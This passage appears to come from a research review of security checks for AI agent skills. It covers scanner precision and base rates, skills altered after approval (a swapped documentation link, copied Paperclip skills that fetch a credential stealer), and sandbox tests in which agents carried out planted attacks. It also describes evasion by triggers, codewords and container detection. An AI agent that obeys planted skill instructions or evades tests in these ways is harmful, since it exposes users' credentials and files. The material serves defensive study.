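Yang and colleagues reviewed the scanners' mistakes by hand. False alarms often arose because a scanner flagged a sensitive operation without checking whether the skill needed it. Some rules also flagged ordinary uses of the word "ignore" as prompt injection, and some scanners counted a file they could not fully inspect as a sign of malice.

They also found that scanners sometimes detected the problem in a malicious skill but still passed the skill. The scanner rated the problem as too minor to block the skill, or its language model classified the finding as harmless or out of scope. A registry could correct some of these errors by changing how a scanner weighs its findings, without improving its ability to detect problems.

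The maintainers of the research skill library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) documented a recurring false alarm. Many of their skills read the user's key for an online service and then contact that same service. Three of the scanner's rules flag this as theft. The maintainers couldn't dismiss every data-theft warning, though, because another rule had found a real problem, which they fixed.

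*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP tool servers, reports similar results. In a manual check, 56% of an ordinary scanner's findings were judged correct. Precision was 79–93% for syntactic problems, which have a narrow textual pattern, such as a library without a fixed version. It fell to 17–24% for semantic problems, which depend on what the program later does with a value, such as whether a piece of text ever reaches the command line. Only 2 of 120 unflagged files contained a real problem.

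Checking a flagged skill against the rest of its repository can remove many false alarms. For example, a skill that runs database commands looks less suspicious inside a database project. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to make this comparison for skills from GitHub that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 prompt had flagged. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill.

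This is good evidence that many of the flags were wrong, but it does not show that 99.5% were. The model received only short extracts from each repository. The 15 remaining cases were those where the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a respectable project could pass. Two researchers also read 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign, but a sample that small could easily contain no malicious ones even if one in ten were malicious overall. An attacker can write a convincing repository around a skill, and skills uploaded directly to ClawHub have no repository to compare them with.

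### How often a flag is right

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a share *b* of skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share *s* of the malicious skills and a share *f* of the others. Its precision is then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, so we can use *b* = 0.16%. SkillsMetric's test gives *s* = 62% and *f* = 4.8%. Chen and colleagues do not state *f*, but it follows from the precision they report and the size of their test set.

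In a registry of 100,000 skills, 160 would then be malicious. The scanner would catch about 100 of them and miss 60. It would also flag 4.8% of the other 99,840 skills, or about 4,800 false alarms, so only about 2 in every 100 flags would be correct.

The base rate is the least certain of these inputs, partly because it depends on the definition of "malicious". When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, they found clear malicious intent in only 95. They considered 34 benign and the other 28 risky or of uncertain intent. The marketplaces had removed all 157. Liu and colleagues, however, call their count a lower bound. If most of the suspicious skills they could not confirm were also malicious, as their spot check suggests, the rate would be about 4%.

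| Base rate | Where it comes from | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The stricter count by Yang and colleagues | 62 | 38 | 4,795 | 1.3% |
| 0.16% | Skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues | 100 | 60 | 4,792 | 2.0% |
| 0.3% | ClawScan's verdicts | 186 | 114 | 4,786 | 3.7% |
| 1.9% | Snyk's check by hand | 1,178 | 722 | 4,709 | 20% |
| 4% | Unconfirmed suspicious skills included | 2,480 | 1,520 | 4,608 | 35% |

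At these error rates, most flags are correct only if more than about 7% of all skills are malicious.

The false alarm rate matters more here than sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.16%, if a scanner caught all 160 malicious skills but flagged 4.8% of the others, only 3.2% of its flags would be right. If it caught 62% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.1% of the others, half its flags would be right. The administrators of the Python package index considered even a 0.1% false alarm rate too high.

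The error rates that Guo and colleagues measured show the same trade-off. At this base rate, Sentry's model-based scanner would catch 157 of the 160 malicious skills but raise about 23,400 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. VirusTotal would catch only 35 and raise about 100 false alarms. About a quarter of its flags would be correct, though its real false alarm rate may be higher.

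Results from real skills suggest the 2% estimate is plausible. Liu and colleagues calculated that Cisco's scanner would have had a precision of at most 1.1% on their collection, even if it had flagged every skill they later confirmed as malicious. SkillsMetric may do somewhat better than 2%, since it flagged only 1.75% of real instruction files. If it still caught 100 malicious skills in every 100,000, about 6% of its flags would be right. But that scan left out the skills' scripts, and without them SkillsMetric would probably catch fewer malicious skills.

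A flag that is right 2% of the time is a poor reason to block a skill, but it can help a registry decide what to check first. A flagged skill is about 13 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one. Checking all 4,900 flagged skills by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 400 hours. The reviewers could find up to 100 malicious skills but would not see the 60 that the scanner passed.

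## Extensions that changed after approval

A scanner can be right about every file it reads and still approve a skill that later harms its users, because the author may publish a new version or a page that the skill links to may change. Security researchers call a change between the check and the use a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives skill packages as an example, because the host checks a package's signature at installation and relies on that result whenever the agent later uses the skill.

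### A link whose page changed

In June 2026, the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a tool for building a promotional web page with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

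The skill's files contained no malicious code. They directed the agent to a page of installation instructions for Stitch, on a web domain that AIR owned. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that Skills.sh uses, read the files and passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that had the agent download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

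AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. The Hacker News points out that nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and that AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills, which it promoted at the end of its report.

Part of the story can be checked in GitHub's public records, where Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the request to add the skill, the review, and the file itself, which was still online in September. The file links to AIR's domain, presents the documentation there as authoritative, and instructs the agent to handle installation without bothering the user. The file can't show what the linked page contained in June or how many agents opened that page.

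Hoppe writes that the usual scanners could not have caught this, because an honest skill for new software might contain the same instructions. That is true of scanners that look only for suspicious text. But the bundle contained the address, which was wrong because Google's Stitch is on a Google domain. A reviewer who checked who owned the domain could have rejected the skill without knowing what the page would later contain. This check would not help if an attacker took over the real developer's website.

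### Clean copies that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack in which the skills' own files changed. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which had begun to collect installs on Skills.sh by 5 July. The copied skills were still identical to the originals at that point.

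On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document that instructed agents to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and access keys, and sent whatever it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The listings kept their install counts from before the malicious change, and that day the skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list.

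By 2 August, the install counters for these skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Skills.sh counts installs rather than people, so one user can appear many times, and Zenity Labs added together the counters of several skills that shared a repository and referred to each other. If people usually installed six of them together, the total would represent about 280,000 installations of the set. Many of those users may never have run the malicious program, because their agents had no reason to open the setup document. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were.

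Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. This did not remove copies from users' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* warned that users would have to delete those themselves.

The same attacker also published two packages on the Python index PyPI. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for three weeks. One attacker is too little evidence for comparing the two registries, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the packages contained the credential-stealing code, while the skills contained only an instruction to fetch it. Even so, the new setup document contained something for a scanner to find, and AIR's skill did not.

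### The same gap in Alexa skills

Extensions for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, also called skills, had this problem years earlier. Amazon converts a user's speech into a structured request and sends it to code that the developer controls, often on the developer's own server. Alexa then reads the reply aloud. In 2021, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues reported in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* that Amazon tested each skill before publishing it and again if the developer changed the kinds of request it accepted. Changing the code behind the skill did not trigger a new test.

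To demonstrate this, they published a trip-planning skill. After Amazon approved it, they changed the code so that the skill asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. They did not collect any users' data.

The researchers also collected data on 90,194 Alexa skills from seven national stores. They used it to study things like misleading names and privacy policies, so 90,194 is not the number of skills that changed after approval.

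Amazon's certification included running the skills, so behaviour testing before release, like static review, cannot detect changes made after approval. A sandbox test of AIR's skill before the swap would have shown an agent following Google's real documentation.

Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, found that Amazon also tested skills after publication. They published eight harmless skills and then changed them to request personal information that the skills didn't need. Amazon removed all eight within about a week. The tests started about a week after publication and stopped about seven weeks later. A skill that began requesting such information only after the tests had ended stayed in the store for several months, until the researchers removed it. The tests missed another skill because it asked for a phone number only after an unusual series of requests.

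Like Amazon, a registry that lists tool bundles running on their developers' servers can test what a server does during review, but the developer can later change the code without uploading anything.

### How often extensions change for the worse

These cases prove that an extension can turn harmful after approval, and the Paperclip copies prove that criminals use the method. The cases don't show how common it is or how many similar skills went unnoticed. AIR and the Alexa researchers made the changes themselves, and Zenity Labs came across its case while looking for malware to present at a conference.

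Skills that could change in this way are easier to count. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills rely on remote content. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of these sources may be ordinary documentation, so the figure measures exposure rather than attacks.

A link in a skill can also become unsafe without the skill's author doing anything. AIR later found 925 skills that depended on dead links, and registered the links itself. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* says this gave AIR control of roughly 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. But an agent is at risk only when it opens the link, so AIR may have been able to instruct fewer agents than that. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, and AIR released a scanner on the day it published this finding.

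*Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar discovery by Manifold Security. The skills used certain web addresses as examples, and those addresses now sent some visitors to scams. The redirects were *cloaked*, so other visitors saw nothing wrong. An agent may have no reason to open an example address, so the 349 skills did not necessarily harm anyone.

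AIR, Zenity Labs and Manifold all sell security products, so they benefit when people worry about this risk. That is a reason to look closely at what they counted to get their largest numbers, but the public skill file and the removals by Vercel and Microsoft don't depend on those numbers.

### Is everything that will run inside the bundle?

For the invoice skill, the answer to Q3 is no, because of the page of expense categories. A reviewer can tell this from SKILL.md, but can't tell what the page will contain next month.

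This is a different obstacle from undecidability. Rice's theorem concerns programs whose text determines what they compute, even though no algorithm can always work it out. The invoice skill's text doesn't determine what the agent will do, because the page's owner could leave the page alone or add an instruction to email every invoice to a stranger. The bundle is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who has only the bundle must give the same verdict in both, even with a machine that could solve the halting problem.

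Q3 is also undecidable in general, because it includes whether a script will ever download and execute something. A registry can instead run a narrower, syntactic check that the skill comes with a list of dependencies, that every item on the list is in the bundle, and that each one matches a recorded hash. A program can do this without error.

But no program can always determine whether the list is complete. An instruction such as "follow the company's current expense policy" contains no address, but the agent may go online to find the policy. To guarantee that the agent uses nothing from outside, the host program also has to block network access while the skill is in use.

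Few skills are ready for such a check. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 549 skills from two public repositories. The skill format does not require a header field listing dependencies, and none of the skills had one. Links in 67 of them led outside the skill's folder. Of the 526 skills with additional files, only 21 named every such file by its exact path.

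### Pinning, signing and rescanning

Registries and host programs have several ways to deal with later changes. They work differently depending on what changes:

| Measure | The skill's files change | A linked page changes | Code on the developer's server changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the skill's files by hash | Users keep the approved version until they update | No effect | No effect |
| Copy outside content into the bundle and pin it | Same as above | Prevents the change from reaching the agent | Works only if the code can move into the bundle |
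| Sign each release | Shows whose key signed the new files | No effect | No effect |
| Scan each new release | May catch the change | No new release, so no scan | No new release, so no scan |
| Retest on a schedule | May catch the change late | May catch it late | May catch it late |

Pinning has to include whatever the pinned files load. Zhu and Wang describe a skill that a user has authorised to make one payment. The skill relies on a helper skill with no fixed version. A newer version of the helper changes the recipient, while the main skill's folder and signature stay the same.

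Zhu and Wang's system, ClosureBound, computes one fingerprint for a skill and all its dependencies. It recomputes the fingerprint just before a payment or other lasting action, and refuses the action or asks for new authorisation if anything has changed. The guarantee holds only if ClosureBound has found every dependency and every such action passes through it. They tested a small reference version on 40 prepared scenarios, so it is still unclear how well it works with real agents. ClosureBound also can't verify that a remote service is honest, and an unchanged web address doesn't prove that the code behind it is unchanged.

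A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files. Nobody else can alter them unnoticed, but they may still be unsafe. The Paperclip impostor could have signed both the clean and the malicious versions. A signature would have exposed the impostor only to users who already knew the real project's key.

Scanning every release, as ClawHub does, would have given a scanner a chance to find the malicious setup document, but it also means more scans and more false alarms for the registry. A skill that rewrites itself on the user's computer, as the one for moltbook.com did, never goes back to the registry. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that the host program treat such a rewrite as a new skill. The program would ask the person in charge for permission, record the file's hash before and after the rewrite, and require a new check before the next session.

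Scheduled retests can include linked pages, but an attacker can put up a harmful page between two visits or show the scanner a harmless one. The Alexa experiments suggest that retesting should continue as long as the skill is available, because an attacker can wait for a fixed testing period to end.

### Skills that need live data

Pinned content goes out of date. The author of the invoice skill could copy the expense categories into the bundle and publish a new version whenever they change, but users who didn't update would keep sorting invoices into old categories. The problem is more serious for pinned libraries, because users don't receive security fixes until the author releases an update.

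Some content cannot usefully be pinned because a skill has to fetch it anew each time, such as exchange rates or the weather. The skill's author can still pin the instructions and let only the data change. For example, the invoice script could download the categories itself and accept only names that use permitted characters and stay within a length limit. Whoever controlled the page could still supply wrong categories, but would have much less room to slip in instructions for the agent.

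This doesn't work for a skill that must read free text, such as one that summarises the news. The language model reads the article and the skill's instructions as text in the same context window, and it can't reliably keep an instruction in the article from influencing it. The host program can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do after it opens the article, but some skills would then lose functions their users want.

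## Running the extension to see what it does

Q4 is whether an agent that follows the invoice skill would delete files the user wants to keep. The answer isn't in the bundle, because it depends on the model that interprets "tidy up", the *agent framework* (the program that connects the model to its tools, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw), and what is in the user's folders.

The same skill can therefore be safe for one user and cause another to lose their invoices. Running it gives some of the missing information, but only about the model, framework and files used in the test.

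### The same skills in different agents

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the agent matters, using 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. In every task, the user makes an ordinary request and the agent has a skill installed for it. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills.

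In one task, for example, the user wants to email a status update, and a template in the skill adds a hidden second recipient. The attack succeeds if the agent puts that address in the message. The researchers defined what would count as success for each task before running it, and used fake servers and passwords so that no attack could do real harm.

Before running anything, they gave the skills to six scanners:

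| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, rules only | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, rules only | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with a model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a model | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own prompt to GPT-5.4-mini | 80 | 2 |

The last scanner had an advantage because the people who wrote its prompt also chose the attacks. They then ran the skills in several agents. In the plain setup, the model had only a few basic tools and no framework.

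| Model and setup | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Not reached, or no sign of it | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, plain | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
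| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |

The attack totals for Claude Haiku are poor evidence that Claude Code made it less safe. Attacks succeeded 72 times in Claude Code and 27 times in the plain setup, but 56 of the 91 plain runs were inconclusive, which can mean a technical fault or too little evidence. Among the runs with a clear outcome, attacks succeeded in 72 of 90 (80%) in Claude Code and 27 of 35 (77%) in the plain setup.

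Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 56 attacks in Claude Code and 30 in the plain setup, but more attacks also succeeded in Claude Code. Every run in Claude Code ended in either a block or a successful attack, while 42 runs in the plain setup ended in neither. Excluding those 42 runs, attacks succeeded in 36% of the plain runs and 37% of the Claude Code runs. Sonnet seems to have followed more of each skill in Claude Code, encountered more of the attacks, and resisted about the same share of them.

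GPT-5.4-mini appears in both tables. As a reviewer it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills, but as an agent in Codex it carried out 64 of the attacks, at least 53 of which came from skills it had flagged. How well a model reviews skills is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when a user has given it a job to finish. Reading the skills was also a better way to find the malicious ones than running them. A skill whose attack Sonnet blocks may still be unsafe for someone who uses Haiku.

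Attacks succeeded most often when they resembled normal setup work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. The agents were better at noticing hidden text and instructions that plainly didn't belong.

Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the saved preferences of an imaginary developer who hates being asked for confirmation and has approved all deletions in advance. In Claude Code, Sonnet then blocked 52 attacks instead of 56. They take this as evidence that a user's settings change the risk. That is plausible, but a difference of four could easily be chance, and successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31.

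The test has other limits. The researchers replaced the part of each framework that carries out actions with their own, so the results don't reflect any protection from the framework's own sandbox. They also tried OpenClaw, but it worked unreliably with the models they chose, and the published outcomes for it add up to 100 although there were only 91 tasks.

### Results from newer models

AgentTrap's models all date from May 2026 or earlier. Later tests used newer ones and still found large differences between frameworks.

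*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) tested attacks that try to leave a lasting change in an agent. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, attacks planted through skills took hold in 1 of 30 cases in one framework and 24 of 30 in another. The agent in the safer framework also completed only 27% of its users' tasks, compared with 53% in the other, so it may have been safer partly because it did less. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 63% of the tasks in the safer framework and none of the attacks took hold.

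*EvoRiskBench* (2026), also from October, measured how much useful work agents do while under attack. Claude Opus 5 completed 73% of its tasks in Claude Code, 30% in OpenClaw and 27% in Codex, which shows that a model's result in one framework can't be assumed to hold in another. These figures don't measure how often the attacks succeeded, and an agent that gave up whenever it noticed something odd would score badly.

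A registry can't run every upload with every combination of model and framework. It could test a few common combinations and publish which ones it used, so users with a different agent would know that the result may not apply to them.

### How execution confirmed 157 malicious skills

Running suspicious skills can also help determine which are malicious. Liu and colleagues started with 98,380 skills from two marketplaces and narrowed them down in three steps.

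1. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns and had GPT-5.2 read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate three to five times in a container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic, file changes and requests to the operating system. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address.
3. Two researchers independently examined those 762, comparing what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were honest tools, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

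One of the 157 was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. It had 487 lines, and the attacker had added only three, which told the agent to run a backup script. A reader might see nothing wrong with a backup, but the script uploaded the user's file to the attacker's server. A record of network traffic plainly shows that kind of connection.

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their method. They tested it on 150 skills they had already confirmed as malicious and 150 in which the pattern search had found nothing. The test therefore left out the difficult cases, which are skills that look suspicious but are not malicious. Half of the test skills were malicious, compared with about one in 600 in the marketplaces. The researchers also report an average of 0.6 false alarms per group of 60 test skills. If about half of each group was malicious, precision was at most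 98%.

Nor can the figure settle what counts as malicious, which is why Yang and colleagues could disagree about some of the 157 skills.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157, unless one adopts a much stricter definition. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also read 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained harmful behaviour that hadn't been triggered and another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. But nobody saw these skills do anything harmful. It would be wrong to add them to the confirmed total, because execution was supposed to improve on judgements made from reading.

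### What each kind of evidence adds

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built in November, that combines three kinds of analysis. Rules first search the files for suspicious patterns. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. Finally, a group of Qwen-based agents weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict.

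The researchers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, and varied what the Qwen agents received:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's own content | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

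The sandbox record helped most. Adding only the rule matches made the system so cautious about flagging skills that it missed 52 malicious ones, twice as many as without the rule matches. When the agents already had the sandbox record, adding the rule matches helped them catch five more malicious skills without missing any they had caught before. If the rule matches made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in sixteen, so I wouldn't put much weight on the final increase from 0.85 to 0.89.

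Some of the gain from the sandbox may not come from execution. The Opus agent also read each skill and reported the instructions it refused to follow, and the system counts these as evidence if it can trace them to the skill's files. The Qwen agents therefore received a second model's reading of the skill as well as the results of running it. The choice of skills may also have favoured execution, because half of the malicious skills in the collection came from MalSkillBench, which selected its generated attacks by running them.

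The system wrongly flagged five of the 60 benign skills, far fewer than the 40 that Cisco's model-based scanner flagged, but that rate would still be too high for a registry. In a registry of 100,000 skills where 0.16% are malicious, the system would catch about 136 of the 160 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 8,300 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Because the test included only 60 benign skills, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 3% to 18%.

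One of the five false alarms was a research skill that reads the user's key for an online service and contacts that service. Its score from the sandbox record was below the malware threshold, and one of the agents' findings described its installation command as harmless. The system's final judge misread this evidence and still called the skill malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100.

*SkillSentry* makes a stronger case for combining reading with running. It first reads a skill to find behaviour that might exceed the advertised purpose, then builds a test for that behaviour. If a script looks for a password file, SkillSentry puts a fake one in the sandbox. It runs the task with and without the skill, in each case with and without the fake file, to avoid attributing to the skill something the agent would have done anyway.

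One skill that SkillSentry tested was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. A model-based reviewer accepted this description and passed the skill. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the script without giving confirmation. The script deleted them, which proved that it didn't wait for confirmation. A careful reader could also have found this, since the script contains the deletion command and no check for confirmation.

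Without guidance from the code, SkillSentry's runs caught only 2% to 8% of the harmful skills. Ordinary tasks rarely create the conditions that trigger a hidden attack. Reading the skills without running them caught 78% to 84%, and the full method caught 95% to 99.5%. The first two results seem to come from only 25 to 50 harmful skills per test set, since the percentages move in steps of two or four points, but the gap is too large for small samples to explain.

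Pandey and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills, including those that didn't look suspicious. They flagged 303 skills as threats by reading them and 44 by running them, but only 11 by both methods. About half of the skills could use a command shell, but only one in twelve did so in its test session. Some skills came with a setup script that no instruction mentioned, so no agent ever ran it.

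### What a test run can miss

A clean run shows only that nothing bad happened under the conditions tested. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore doesn't count a failure to reproduce suspicious behaviour as evidence that a skill is benign. SkillSentry likewise has a separate verdict, "unresolved", for behaviour it couldn't test.

The most obvious reason a malicious extension can look harmless in a test run is that it waits for a trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a skill that downloads more code only if it has administrator rights, the computer's name suggests that a business depends on it, and the time is outside office hours. Two other skills wait for a codeword. A tester who runs such skills on an ordinary test machine during office hours will see nothing unusual.

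Alexander Küchler and colleagues (2021) studied how long a sandbox should run ordinary malware. Most samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten, but 98% of the code the researchers saw running had run within the first two minutes. This suggests that a registry gains little by extending a two-minute test to ten minutes. The finding doesn't cover code that was still waiting to run when the longest test ended.

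Liu and colleagues used a 60-second limit, which is short even by this standard. Skills may need longer than ordinary malware because an agent also spends time reading, choosing actions and waiting for replies from its model.

A tester can search for triggers instead of waiting for them. MineSweeper, which Brumley's group built in 2008, treats inputs such as the date as unknowns. When the program reaches a condition that depends on one of them, MineSweeper works out a value for each result and follows both branches. If a script does harm only in December, the tool will supply a December date.

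This works for conditions that a program can express as solvable equations. It fails if the trigger is a long secret value that the script hides cryptographically. It also fails if the trigger is a sentence in SKILL.md, such as "if these invoices belong to a large company, also send a copy to the auditor", because there are no equations to solve. A tester can ask a language model to suggest situations where that sentence would matter, but the list may be incomplete.

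The sandbox itself can also change the result. Malicious code can check for signs that it is running in a container and do nothing harmful if it finds them. A test folder of invented invoices may also lack what the attack targets, a gap that SkillSentry's decoys are meant to fill.

Testing also misses behavior when the sandbox blocks dangerous actions. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that steps that depend on a blocked action never run. If the sandbox stops a skill from downloading a program, the tester learns that the skill tried to download it but not what the program would have done. To find out, the tester has to let the attack continue against fake data and fake servers, which takes more work to do safely.

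How often an attack succeeds also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested attacks hidden in code repositories rather than skills. In all four combinations of model and framework, attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests. Someone who tested only other requests would have underestimated the risk.

### What 300 clean runs prove

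Because language model output is partly random, the same skill can behave differently in two identical tests. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the skill is safe, and a tester has to repeat the test to estimate how often something goes wrong.

Suppose a tester runs the invoice skill 300 times and it never deletes a file that the user wanted. If it does so in a share *p* of all runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the largest *p* that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

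(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The failure rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

| Clean runs | Failure rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
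| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The shortcut doesn't work for very small numbers, so the first row uses the full equation. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once, and Pandey and colleagues ran most of theirs once.

Even with a limit of 1%, the risk can be high over repeated use. If the skill deleted a wanted file in 1% of runs, someone who used it once a week would have a 41% chance of losing at least one file within a year. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the tester would need 30,000 clean runs, which would take about six weeks at two minutes each, one after another.

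The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of how people will use the skill. If all 300 runs used the same ten invoices, the result applies only to those ten invoices. If most users keep their invoices in a folder with other documents and the tester didn't, the limit may be wrong for most users. And when the model's maker releases a new version, the old runs no longer describe the agent people use.

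The rule of three assumes that the test runs are representative of later use. This assumption fails for a malicious skill because the attacker chooses when it will misbehave. A script that deletes everything on 1 January will pass 300 tests in November, then fail every time on 1 January. The rule is useful for accidents, such as a model misreading "tidy up", but gives no protection against an attacker who has designed the skill to pass the tests.

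### Limiting what a skill can do

Even if neither reading nor testing can prove a skill harmless, a user can limit the harm it could do. The principle of *least privilege* is to give a program only the access it needs for its job. For the invoice skill, that means one folder, one spreadsheet and one web page. If the agent can't open the credentials file while it uses the skill, the skill can't make it send that file, whatever the instructions contain and however the model interprets them.

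*AgentKernel* (2026) lists several existing tools for this, including one from Anthropic that uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The protection covers hidden triggers and changes made after review, as well as anything a reviewer could have seen. It depends on somebody choosing the right restrictions and on the sandbox having no serious flaws.

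Fixed restrictions don't stop an attack that uses access the skill legitimately needs. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) gives the example of a skill that writes a report and emails it to a person the user has named. A malicious version also emails the user's credentials to that person. Both emails go to an approved address, so a list of permitted addresses doesn't block either one.

Their system sets limits for each task. Before the skill runs, a language model proposes a "ticket" that limits who the agent may send data to, what kind of content it may send, and how much it may send in total. The ticket can only narrow the permissions that the user has already granted. An ordinary program then checks every outgoing message against the ticket. Instructions in the skill can't make this program allow an exception, because it doesn't use a language model and never reads them.

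Gao and colleagues tested this with malicious skills and matching harmless versions. Without any check, every attack an agent attempted got through. With a fixed list of permitted addresses, 75% did. With tickets, none did, and the system blocked no harmless skills.

Each task had a clear recipient and a deliverable that a program could check, which made it easier than most office work. A content check blocks only what its definition of acceptable content excludes, so an attacker might still hide a password in a report that looks correct. The experiment covered only messages leaving the computer, so it didn't test whether tickets can stop an agent from deleting local files, the problem in Q4.

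The framework can protect against deletion more simply, by giving the agent a copy of the invoice folder or moving deleted files to a recycle bin that the agent can't empty. The user can then answer Q4 after the deletion, by looking at what the agent removed and restoring anything they wanted to keep. Emails and payments can't be reliably taken back, so they need a check before they happen. But if the framework asks the user about every one, some users will approve everything in advance, like the imaginary developer in AgentTrap.
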